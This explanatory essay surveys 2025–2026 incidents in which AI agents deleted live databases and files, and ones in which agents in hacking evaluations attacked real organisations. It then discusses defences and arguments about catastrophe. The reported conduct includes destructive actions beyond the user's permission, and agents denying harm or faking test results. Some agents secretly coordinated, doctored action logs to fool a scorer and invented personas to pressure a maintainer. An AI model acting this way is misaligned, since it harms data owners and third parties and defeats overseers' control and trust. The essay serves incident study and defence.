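In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a company that runs events for software businesses. The user had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The agent destroyed 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies, according to the AI Incident Database entry that *SNARE* (2026) cites.

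The public explanation is that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* by rebuilding the situation offline. In their version, a user asks an agent to repair a broken search. A project file states that the tests use the same database as the live site, and running the tests wipes one of its tables. Programmers normally run the tests after a repair, so an agent that does the same erases the live records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. In a matched version where the tests used a temporary database, the records stayed intact in all 15 sessions. The researchers could not see Replit's logs, but the result makes the public explanation believable.

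An agent can also act on the wrong target because of a single character. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home directory, because a bare tilde is command-line shorthand for that directory.

An agent can be wrong about whether an earlier step worked, as in a case involving Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a person's own files. Apple's iCloud can save space by moving a file's contents to Apple's servers and leaving an empty placeholder on the computer. According to a user's bug report, Cowork copied some placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals, leaving only empty copies. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt this case, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 destroyed the files in all 12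 runs, half of which ran inside commercial coding agents. The placeholders passed the check that the user had specified, so a person following the same instructions might have lost the files too. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make the mistake.

An agent can cause damage when its password or key lets it do far more than its owner would approve. In April 2026 an agent running Claude deleted the database of PocketOS, a company, in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware, in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, reports that nobody had asked it to. The agent had run into an obstacle and decided that the only way forward was to delete a storage volume at Railway, a hosting provider. Its access was broad enough to allow the deletion.

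A dispute about a 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, also centres on excessive access. Wang and colleagues cite news reports claiming that Kiro, an AI coding tool, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon denied that the tool had taken down its service and blamed misconfigured access controls. Both accounts could be partly right, since the tool may have chosen the deletion and the wrong settings may have permitted it. In 30 runs of a reconstruction, GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment. This doesn't rule out that Kiro chose to do so, because the public reports describe little of what happened before the command.

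Wang and colleagues found better evidence that models treat working access as permission to use it. They built a simulated health portal and a browser that had someone's sign-in saved. The five models they tested used that sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and never entered it in 30 control sessions.

Finally, an agent can lose track of what the user wanted. A safety director at Meta told an assistant called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any itself. When the record of the session grew too long for the model to read, the software replaced the older parts with a summary that left out this instruction. OpenClaw then deleted more than 200 emails.

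### Why an apology explains little

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023. Claude had found one wrong page reference but had not corrected it. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that Claude then told him, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Baude recovered everything from Dropbox.

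Claude's first message was useful because it told Baude which files to look for, and he could check that they were gone. Its later claim of carelessness is much weaker evidence. The public account doesn't establish which command deleted the files or what that command was supposed to do. When Claude apologised, it was continuing a text that described missing files and an angry user, so it was likely to apologise for carelessness regardless of what had caused the deletion.

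Such an apology can also suggest the wrong remedy. The instruction had dropped out of the text OpenClaw's model could read, so a more careful model might have deleted the emails too. But if OpenClaw had said that it was careless about its instructions, the user might have concluded that she needed a more careful model. Zhong and colleagues attribute 28 of their 290 reports to instructions lost in this way, and 38 to instructions that the model still had but ignored. An agent may describe both kinds of failure the same way when it apologises.

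Many agents do not notice that anything has gone wrong. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as normal, 21% apologised and 11% made false claims, such as inventing test results. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. Outsiders rarely have better evidence than the agent's own account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public reports usually lack the agent's written reasoning and browser history, which investigators would need to find the cause.

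### What the agents failed to see

Changing one thing and running the agent again is a more reliable way to find a cause. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a note to every tool result the agent received. They tested each of five models on 7 to 11 reconstructions, chosen because that model had usually caused harm in them. The table shows how often the models still caused harm with the note added.

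| Note attached to each result | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| A neutral note that did not mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| The hazard alone | 58–82% |
| The hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

With Sonnet 4.6, stating only the hazard left harm at 58%. Adding the consequence, for example that the tests drop the live database, nearly eliminated it. Simply repeating the rule in the user's message left harm at 67–80%. This suggests that Sonnet 4.6 often had the fact it needed and did not work out what would follow from it. This is a real gap in its functional understanding, although an easy one to close. (A warning that spells out a disaster also hints that somebody would like the agent to stop, which may account for some of the effect.)

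The transcripts show that in 64 of 164 harmful sessions with Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero, but never named the hazard before acting. In the other 100 sessions, the agent may have lacked the information, and a person looking at the same screen might have made the same mistake.

Misreading does not explain every case. Wang and colleagues also stopped sessions just before the harmful step and showed the model a warning. In 37 of 98 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model usually took the step anyway, and none of the researchers' other changes helped much either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of a different kind, in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

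### How many incidents have there been?

Several groups have collected incidents, but nobody knows how often agents cause accidents, because nobody counts the tasks that go well. The collections give some idea of what share of harmful incidents involve no attacker. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviewed more than 7,200 public reports up to May 2026 and verified 344 cases of harm to organisations, 188 of them without an outside attacker. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits if companies worry about such harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 events, including attacks that researchers had only demonstrated. Kumar, HN and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products. The table includes only the registry's cases of real harm in which a generative AI system acted, and only the incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection that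 caused harm outside tests.

| Collection | Cases of actual harm | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 72 | 62 (86%) |
| Cyera | 344 | 188 (55%) |
| Kumar and colleagues | 81 | 34 (42%) |

The shares differ so much partly because the groups count different things. Wang and colleagues leave out cases where an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, while Kumar and colleagues include misuse. The collections also overlap, so adding them together would count Replit's deletion more than once. Accidents make up a large part of the known harm, but we can't conclude that they make up most of it.

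In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) found 547 confirmed safety failures in public bug reports about coding agents, the largest academic set of real accidents. They conclude that the most consequential failures happened during ordinary tasks, not misuse. But bug reports probably undercount misuse, because users file them when their own work goes wrong, and criminals whose agents work well have no reason to file them.

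Public reports can also blame an agent for something that people did. Tom's Hardware repeats a claim that an AI agent deleted the entire edit of a Swedish television show in October 2026, weeks before its release. According to Wang and colleagues, the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, so the case is disputed at best. They had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they checked. The error was usually in a number, a date or the name of a model.

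Wang and colleagues found 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. More people were using agents and journalists were paying more attention, so the rise does not show that agents had become more likely to cause harm. There is some evidence that they had become less likely to. On 63 reconstructions that the researchers could run with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15–35% for the five older models.

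### When a better agent causes more damage

Dennett feared that people would hand over authority to machines because they overestimated what the machines comprehend. A simple calculation shows how this could increase the damage even while the machines improve. If agents take N actions a year, each with a chance p of destroying something, and a share u of the losses cannot be undone, the expected loss is

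L = N × p × [u × C + (1 − u) × c],

where C is the cost of a permanent loss and c is the cost of one that somebody can repair.

If a company's agents took 200,000 actions a year and one in 20,000 destroyed something, the company should expect ten destructive errors a year. If one of the ten caused a permanent loss costing $50,000 and the other nine caused repairable losses costing $500 each, the total would be $54,500, and the permanent loss would account for 92% of it.

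| Change | Destructive errors a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $54,500 |
| The agent makes half as many errors per action | 5 | $27,250 |
| Backups cut permanent losses from 10% to 1% | 10 | $9,950 |
| Half as many errors per action, but ten times as many actions | 50 | $272,500 |
| The same, with the backups | 50 | $49,750 |

If a company switches to an agent with half the error rate but gives it ten times as much work, it loses five times as much. Good backups more than offset this increase, and they help more than halving the error rate does.

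All these numbers are invented. The share of permanent losses is the hardest to estimate. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, owners could not fully recover from 40% of the losses with known outcomes. Using that share would raise the company's expected loss to $203,000, but 40% is probably too high for most workplaces, since few people publicly report a mistake they fixed in a minute.

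The example also shows why experience can mislead people. Only one action in 200,000 causes a permanent loss, so somebody who watches the first 20,000 actions has about a 90% chance of seeing none. After five weeks of quick and mostly good work, it would be natural to give the agent the password to the live database, even though it may understand the risk no better than it did on the first day.

Developers do hand over this kind of authority, though not always for Dennett's reason. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 62% of the developers it surveyed were very or extremely concerned about agents running unsafe commands, but the more concerned developers did not approve actions more carefully. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six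 of seven types of action, perhaps because they use agents more. It seems that people can know an agent may misunderstand and still let it proceed, because checking every step takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### People delete databases too

Human operators make similar mistakes, which is the usual reply. Knight Capital's technicians responded to a faulty server by spreading the fault to seven more. When Claude Code, another Anthropic agent, removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club in 2026, the owner, Alexey Grigorev, described the act as his own in the title of his account, "How I Dropped Our Production Database".

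The reply would be stronger if somebody had compared people with agents. Wang and colleagues tested only models in their reconstructions, and nobody can work out a rate for either group from the public collections. If experienced engineers had faced the same shared database under the same time pressure, we would know whether running the tests was a failure peculiar to AI or a mistake most people would make.

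One result supports the comparison with human accidents. Differences between situations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between models explained only 2%. A badly arranged system tends to cause mistakes no matter who works on it, and accident investigators often find the same with people.

But the same result means that switching to another company's model offers little protection, because that model will probably make the same mistake. An agent that makes a mistake in one setup may repeat it for every customer with that setup. An employee who once nearly deleted a database will probably remember and can warn the others, but an agent starts its next session without that memory unless somebody has recorded what happened. Speed matters too, since nobody at PocketOS could have stepped in during those nine seconds.

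Even if an AI agent makes no more errors per action than a person, it can do more damage in a day because it can take more actions. Companies already protect themselves from well-meaning employees who misunderstand things, and they can use most of the same protections with agents, since these don't depend on what the employee or agent understands.

### Limiting the damage whatever the agent understands

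The simplest protection is to withhold access. An agent without the password to the live database cannot delete it, however badly it misreads the situation. Wang and colleagues tested defences taken from the original reports or the companies' fixes, such as separate passwords, spending limits and confirmation steps. The five models caused harm in 1–7% of sessions with these defences and in 18–33% without any, although the two sets of reconstructions were not identical.

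Blocking particular commands is less reliable than withholding access. An agent that cannot use the usual delete command can delete the same file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which an agent could get around limits on its built-in tools through the command line. The agent may treat a blocked command like any other technical fault and look for another way to finish its task, without trying to evade a restriction.

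Asking a person to confirm each risky step works well if the person pays attention. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a simulated user who approved only what the task required prevented all harm in 135 sessions. However, GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of its tasks with this safeguard (7 of 27) than without any (94 of 234). Real people are less strict than the simulated user. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them. The highest rate came from people who had written their own permission rules beforehand, though they saw only the actions that their rules sent to them for approval.

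Approval prompts can fail even when people read them carefully, because a prompt usually shows the command but not what it will do. Someone who approves "run the tests" has no reason to think of the customer records unless they already know what the agent didn't, that the tests use the live database. A few confirmations, limited to irreversible steps and explaining the consequences, should therefore work better than constant requests.

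Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce how often agents need to ask users for confirmation. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agents thought the changes served their goal, but the original files were still there, so the user could reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

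Separate backups serve the same purpose more crudely. Because Dropbox had kept earlier versions of his files, Baude lost only some time. The backups have to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, or it may delete them along with everything else.

Restoring a backup cannot undo some agent errors, such as sending money or revealing a password to a stranger. In February 2026, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet sent a stranger tokens worth about $441,000, apparently because it confused the units of the amount. The newer models that Wang and colleagues tested did not repeat the mistake, including in 60 runs with GPT-5.6-luna, but a spending limit would have stopped the original transfer without any improvement in the model.

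## Did the agents that attacked real systems in 2026 know what they were doing?

Most of the agents that deleted people's files were doing an assigned job and got a fact wrong. Three other sets of attacks are harder to classify. During tests of their hacking skill, AI agents attacked real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed such a case within about two weeks in the summer of 2026.

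An agent knows, in the functional sense, that a target is off limits if it has that information and can use it when choosing what to do. An agent may realise that a company is real but wrongly believe that it has permission to attack it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string called a flag. They were told to use only that weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task.

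OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and got into private databases and code. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

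The agents often knew that they weren't authorized to attack these systems, according to their recorded reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues studied in August. This is evidence against Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and might not even have considered its work cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The investigators found no agent that had concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test. However, they looked for this in only 10 to 30 of about 1,300 transcripts, so they did not establish that all 700 agents knew.

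A few agents hesitated. One judged the attack malicious and took no part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. In another case, an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A second agent, apparently the one that had found the credentials used to start the attack, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed.

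Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. One noticed exposed credentials and reasoned that reporting them wasn't its task.

### Three companies mistaken for a simulation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and had set no limits on where they could look for the flag. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had misunderstood each other.

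In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but this never led it to stop the attack. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it later dismissed this concern. It did not recognise the genuine authorities that vouched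 for the security of its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. A model's training text stops some time before its release, which may be why the true date looked false. When automated scanners began to install the package, Mythos assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise.

In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, treating everything it reached as simulated. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

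### An attempt to deceive a programmer

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that the instructions listed which networks were in and out of bounds, but did not say how agents could use the public internet or forbid them to manipulate people. In several runs, the instructions mistakenly marked the intended way in as out of bounds, so the task looked impossible within the rules. That mistake can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

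AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Most of these actions were connected with one long effort by Mythos 5. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for names related to its fictional target. It found a real project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the task, and tried to get malicious code into the project. It invented people to vouch for the code and put pressure on a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

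When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent planned when to post a supportive comment from a second invented person so that it would seem independent. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces this part of AISI's technical report. The plan relied on predicting what a suspicious reader would infer, which is close to the planning theory of mind that o3 seemed to lack in the MindGames experiments. Yet the agent was apparently wrong about whether the project had anything to do with its task, which is a much simpler question.

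It is also unclear whether the agent thought its readers were real people. The analysis so far "presents a mixed picture", and AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

### Mistaken, knowing or never considering the question

The agents may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, known the systems were off limits and attacked them anyway, or never considered whether the systems were part of the exercise. The table shows what the recorded reasoning suggests about each group of agents.

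| Agents | Did they think the target was real? | Did they think the attack was allowed? | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Apparently | Often wrote that it was not | Nearly all went on |
| Opus 4.7 | Eventually, in all four runs | In two runs, by treating the company as part of the exercise | Went on |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | No, after an early doubt | Yes, because it was a simulation | Went on |
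| Anthropic's research model | Eventually | Apparently not, once it saw the target was real | Stopped |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Unclear | Unclear | Went on |

The answer differs between agents. Mythos 5 seems to have been mistaken about what it was doing in Anthropic's test, while many of the Hugging Face agents seem to have known. Agents that never considered the question are harder to identify, because not thinking about something leaves no record. Wijk and colleagues did find agents that joined a group's work with little thought, even about whether it would help with their own task. After Hugging Face had begun to shut the agents out, one of them got an error message, guessed that a service was overloaded and decided to wait. In the reasoning that the investigators quote, it doesn't consider that somebody might have noticed the attack.

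Experimenters could separate the readings by restarting a run just before the attack and changing one thing, as Wang and colleagues did with the deletion accidents. They could give the agent proof that the target belongs to an outsider, or they could merely ask who owns the target and add no new facts. Each reading predicts a different pattern:

| What the experimenter adds | If the agent was mistaken | If it knew | If it never considered the question |
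|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that an outsider owns the target | Stops | Goes on | Probably stops |
| Only a question about who owns it | Goes on | Goes on | Often stops |

These predictions assume that an agent that is mistaken or hasn't thought about the matter would respect the owner once it had the facts. An agent can also take a question, like a warning, as a hint to stop, so the experimenters would need to ask equally pointed questions about harmless steps for comparison.

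Nobody seems to have run this experiment for these attacks. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that made up most of the Hugging Face group. Anthropic's cases come closest to the first row of the table, because two of its models found good evidence on their own that a target was real. Anthropic's research model stopped and Opus 4.7 continued, but they had different tasks and saw different evidence.

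### How far the recorded reasoning can be trusted

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence of what it believed than an apology afterwards, because that reasoning is part of the input when the model chooses its next step. But the stated reason may not be the one that drives the action. Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation rested on weak evidence and reached a convenient conclusion, which in a person would look like an excuse. Researchers could test this by showing Mythos 5 the same connection details and date when no attack depended on the answer. If it then judged the environment to be real, the original argument was probably a rationalisation, whereas if it repeated the mistake, the error was probably genuine.

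Anthropic favours the more innocent explanation. It calls the models' false belief "arguably" reasonable and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It has an obvious interest in that view, although it also admits that Mythos went to lengths that should have made it stop regardless of what it believed. To open a PyPI account, Mythos looked for an email address, then a phone number to get the email address, then money to pay for the phone number, and few simulations would include all of those steps.

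An agent that writes that it lacks permission must have that information in some form, though it could also have the information without writing it down. The Hugging Face agents seem to have been fairly candid in their reasoning. They worked hard to alter the records of their actions to fool an automated scorer, but showed little interest in altering their written thoughts, which a scorer with full access could also have read. One of them wondered whether anybody logged its thoughts at all.

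Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of actions, though the ones they found were all small and obvious tests. A sympathetic reader would be more likely to miss signs that an agent knew it was doing wrong than to invent them. Sol's sympathy therefore does little to weaken the finding that agents often knew the attack was out of scope, but it might well have hidden worse behaviour.

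The evidence from AISI's test is weaker because Willison reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, not the model's own words. A summary can make a passing doubt look like a firm belief, or omit the doubt entirely.

### Chasing a score that was no use to anyone

The Hugging Face agents had an odd reason for their attack. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not earned. They hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think this mattered more to them than stealing solutions. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier marked 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and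 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records. (An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.)

The agents attacked a company largely to learn how to get past a scorer that they thought read transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in the flags they already had.

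OpenAI runs such tests to find out how well its models can hack, and a faked pass on an impossible task gives it false information. The agents may have known this too. They could state the rule they were breaking, and they might have explained the reason for it if asked. But the purpose of the test had little influence on what they did. An agent can pursue a goal without regard for its purpose, because it needs to know only what counts as success. A salesman paid for each signed contract can meet his target by signing up customers who will never pay, whether or not he understands how the firm makes money.

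Hundreds of agents worked together for days towards an aim that nobody had given them. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something, so it isn't enough to say that each agent wanted a high score for itself. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this behaviour.

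OpenAI describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". They also fit Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment, at least for the agents that knew the attack was out of scope. So a poor grasp of the situation and a wrong goal can contribute to the same harm. If the agents had understood the scorer better, they would probably have cheated on the test without attacking Hugging Face.

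### Do more capable models do this less?

Anthropic found some encouragement in its three cases because the newest model was the one that stopped, but it warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. AISI's July figures don't suggest a simple trend either. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). That comparison is also shaky because the runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

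Counts of completed attacks can mislead because they combine how often a model attempts an attack with how often it succeeds. Suppose an older model attempts unsanctioned attacks in 40% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while a newer one attempts them in 30% of runs and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. The newer model completes an attack in 24% of runs and the older one in 4%, even though the newer one attempts attacks less often. Testers should therefore report attempts and successes separately, since a rise in completed attacks might reflect more skill, less restraint or both.

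Results from simulations are even harder to interpret. A model that recognises a simulation may attack more freely because it knows nobody will get hurt. A more capable model might therefore attack more often in simulations and less often in the real world. It might also behave well in a developer's tests because it recognises them as tests. Testers cannot rule this out without measuring what the model believed about its surroundings.

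Better functional understanding should prevent some harm. If Mythos 5 meant what it wrote about the real internet, it would not have published its package had it known where it was. In AISI's test, an agent that understood its task better would have seen that the GitHub project was unrelated to that task. But an agent that understood people better might have persuaded the maintainer to accept the code. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

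The total harm can therefore rise while the number of incidents falls. For example, in every 1,000 tasks, an older agent might cause 20 accidents by misreading its situation and knowingly exceed its limits ten times, succeeding only once. A newer agent might cause only five accidents and exceed its limits just as often, but succeed six times because it understands its targets better. The number of harmful incidents would fall from 21 to 11. But if each successful attack does ten times as much damage as an accident, the total damage would rise from the equivalent of 30 accidents to 65.

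Anthropic writes that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends on the model's understanding of its situation. That is true of an agent that would stop once it had the facts, as the research model did. But Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it was inside a real company's systems, so a clearer view of its situation would not have been enough. To find out whether a more capable model is safer, testers would have to measure how often it recognises that a target is real and off limits, and how often it then stops.

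## Does a catastrophe need a planner that understands?

None of the agents that attacked real organisations in 2026 came close to causing a catastrophe. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and started AMI Labs, blames those incidents on leaky sandboxes (the sealed-off computer environments in which developers test AI). He also has no worries about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

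A leak in the sandbox explains how an agent got out but not why it then attacked anyone, since a chess program in the same sandbox would have done nothing. Sceptics have a better reason for calm, which is that taking lasting control of humanity would require a much longer plan than breaking into a database, and perhaps a kind of understanding that AI systems lack.

### The argument and who makes it

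The sceptics' case has three premises:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would have to carry out a long plan while people adapted to stop it.
2. Such a plan needs accurate predictions about unfamiliar situations.
3. AI systems have no genuine understanding, and without it they cannot make those predictions.

In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a blog post for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Walid Saba argues that harm needs a plan. A system that set out to annihilate humanity would have to divide this goal into subgoals and know that it had achieved each one before moving on to the next. To know that, it would have to know what is now true that was not true before. Saba holds that LLMs cannot tell what is true, so they could never follow such a plan.

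He was writing about "passive" models that only produce text, whereas an agent can check many of its steps. His point is stronger when the agent can't quickly check something, such as whether an official has become suspicious.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning behind Lex Fridman's podcast guests' views on AI. LeCun, one of those guests, argued that an AI trying to manipulate someone would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead. An attacker would therefore have to keep beating defenders with similar tools.

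LeCun also believes that planning requires accurate predictions. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), AMI Labs is building world models so that its systems can "anticipate the outcome of their own actions". In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith give a mathematical reason to doubt that any machine will predict human affairs well. They argue that people and societies are complex systems, which keep changing with their context and have no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and approximately, and computers can run only mathematical models.

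*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025) argues that no machine will ever match human intelligence. LeCun made a narrower claim in a September lecture, saying LLMs are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). In Seoul on October 12, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

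LeCun is trying to build what he says LLMs lack. If he succeeds, his criticisms of LLMs will be no reason to think the new systems are safe. He would have to rely on his other reasons for not worrying, such as his expectation that AI will improve gradually and that good safety standards will make developing it safer than building a jet.

Some people who fear catastrophe agree that it may require understanding. McAleese (2022) guessed in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligent AI created that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. But he also wrote that an AI "might need" deep understanding across many fields to be a major source of such risk. To invent and deploy a dangerous new technology, for example, it might have to understand scientific papers, run experiments and predict how people would respond. He thought GPT-3 and similar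 systems fell well short of this.

### When a person supplies the plan

The argument assumes that the AI must do the planning. Saba makes this explicit by setting aside harm from people misusing a tool. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a critical survey of arguments like his, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply that even a completely benign system would be a disaster in the wrong hands.

Suppose a group wants to build a weapon, and the project has six stages. The group has an 80% chance of completing each of four stages but only a 10% chance at each of the other two, where it lacks expertise. Its chance of finishing is 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.4%. If help from an AI system raised the chance at each of those two stages to 80%, the group's chance of finishing would be 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%. The system could give that help without understanding what the project was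 for or being able to plan more than one stage.

These numbers are invented, and advice doesn't always help this much. A stage may require hands-on skill or materials that the group cannot buy, and people without expertise may not notice when the AI gives them a wrong answer. But a human planner can supply what sceptics say AI lacks, because the human knows what the weapon is for and can change the plan when the police get close.

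Misuse could plausibly cause a catastrophe when the weapon keeps causing harm without further effort by the attacker. A pathogen, for example, spreads from person to person after its release, so nobody has to keep outwitting the authorities. Most other misuse, including most computer crime, would cause serious but not catastrophic harm, because each further victim takes more work and gives defenders another chance to respond.

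### When many systems fail together

A catastrophe could also happen without any planner. Suppose AI agents run 20 regional power grids, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 grids fail on the same day is one in 10<sup>40</sup>. If the agents are copies of one model and a single unusual event makes them all fail, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, raises a similar worry that unthinking software could already make decisions faster than people can follow and remove the spare capacity that keeps essential systems running.

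The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the risk of catastrophe very seriously, but his paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a good reason to expect that people would contain most failures of this kind. He compares an ordinary malfunction to a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage may be terrible but nothing is trying to prevent the clean-up. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not resist when people switch it off.

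A failure across many grids could cause mass harm, especially if repairs took months. It would be a catastrophe only if it did irreversible damage before anyone could respond, or disabled so much that people could no longer organise a recovery. The systems that control the use of nuclear weapons are among the few that could do that much damage so quickly.

### When leaders take a model's advice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence those people by assessing the enemy or recommending a response. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how models behave in a nuclear crisis by having them play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers.

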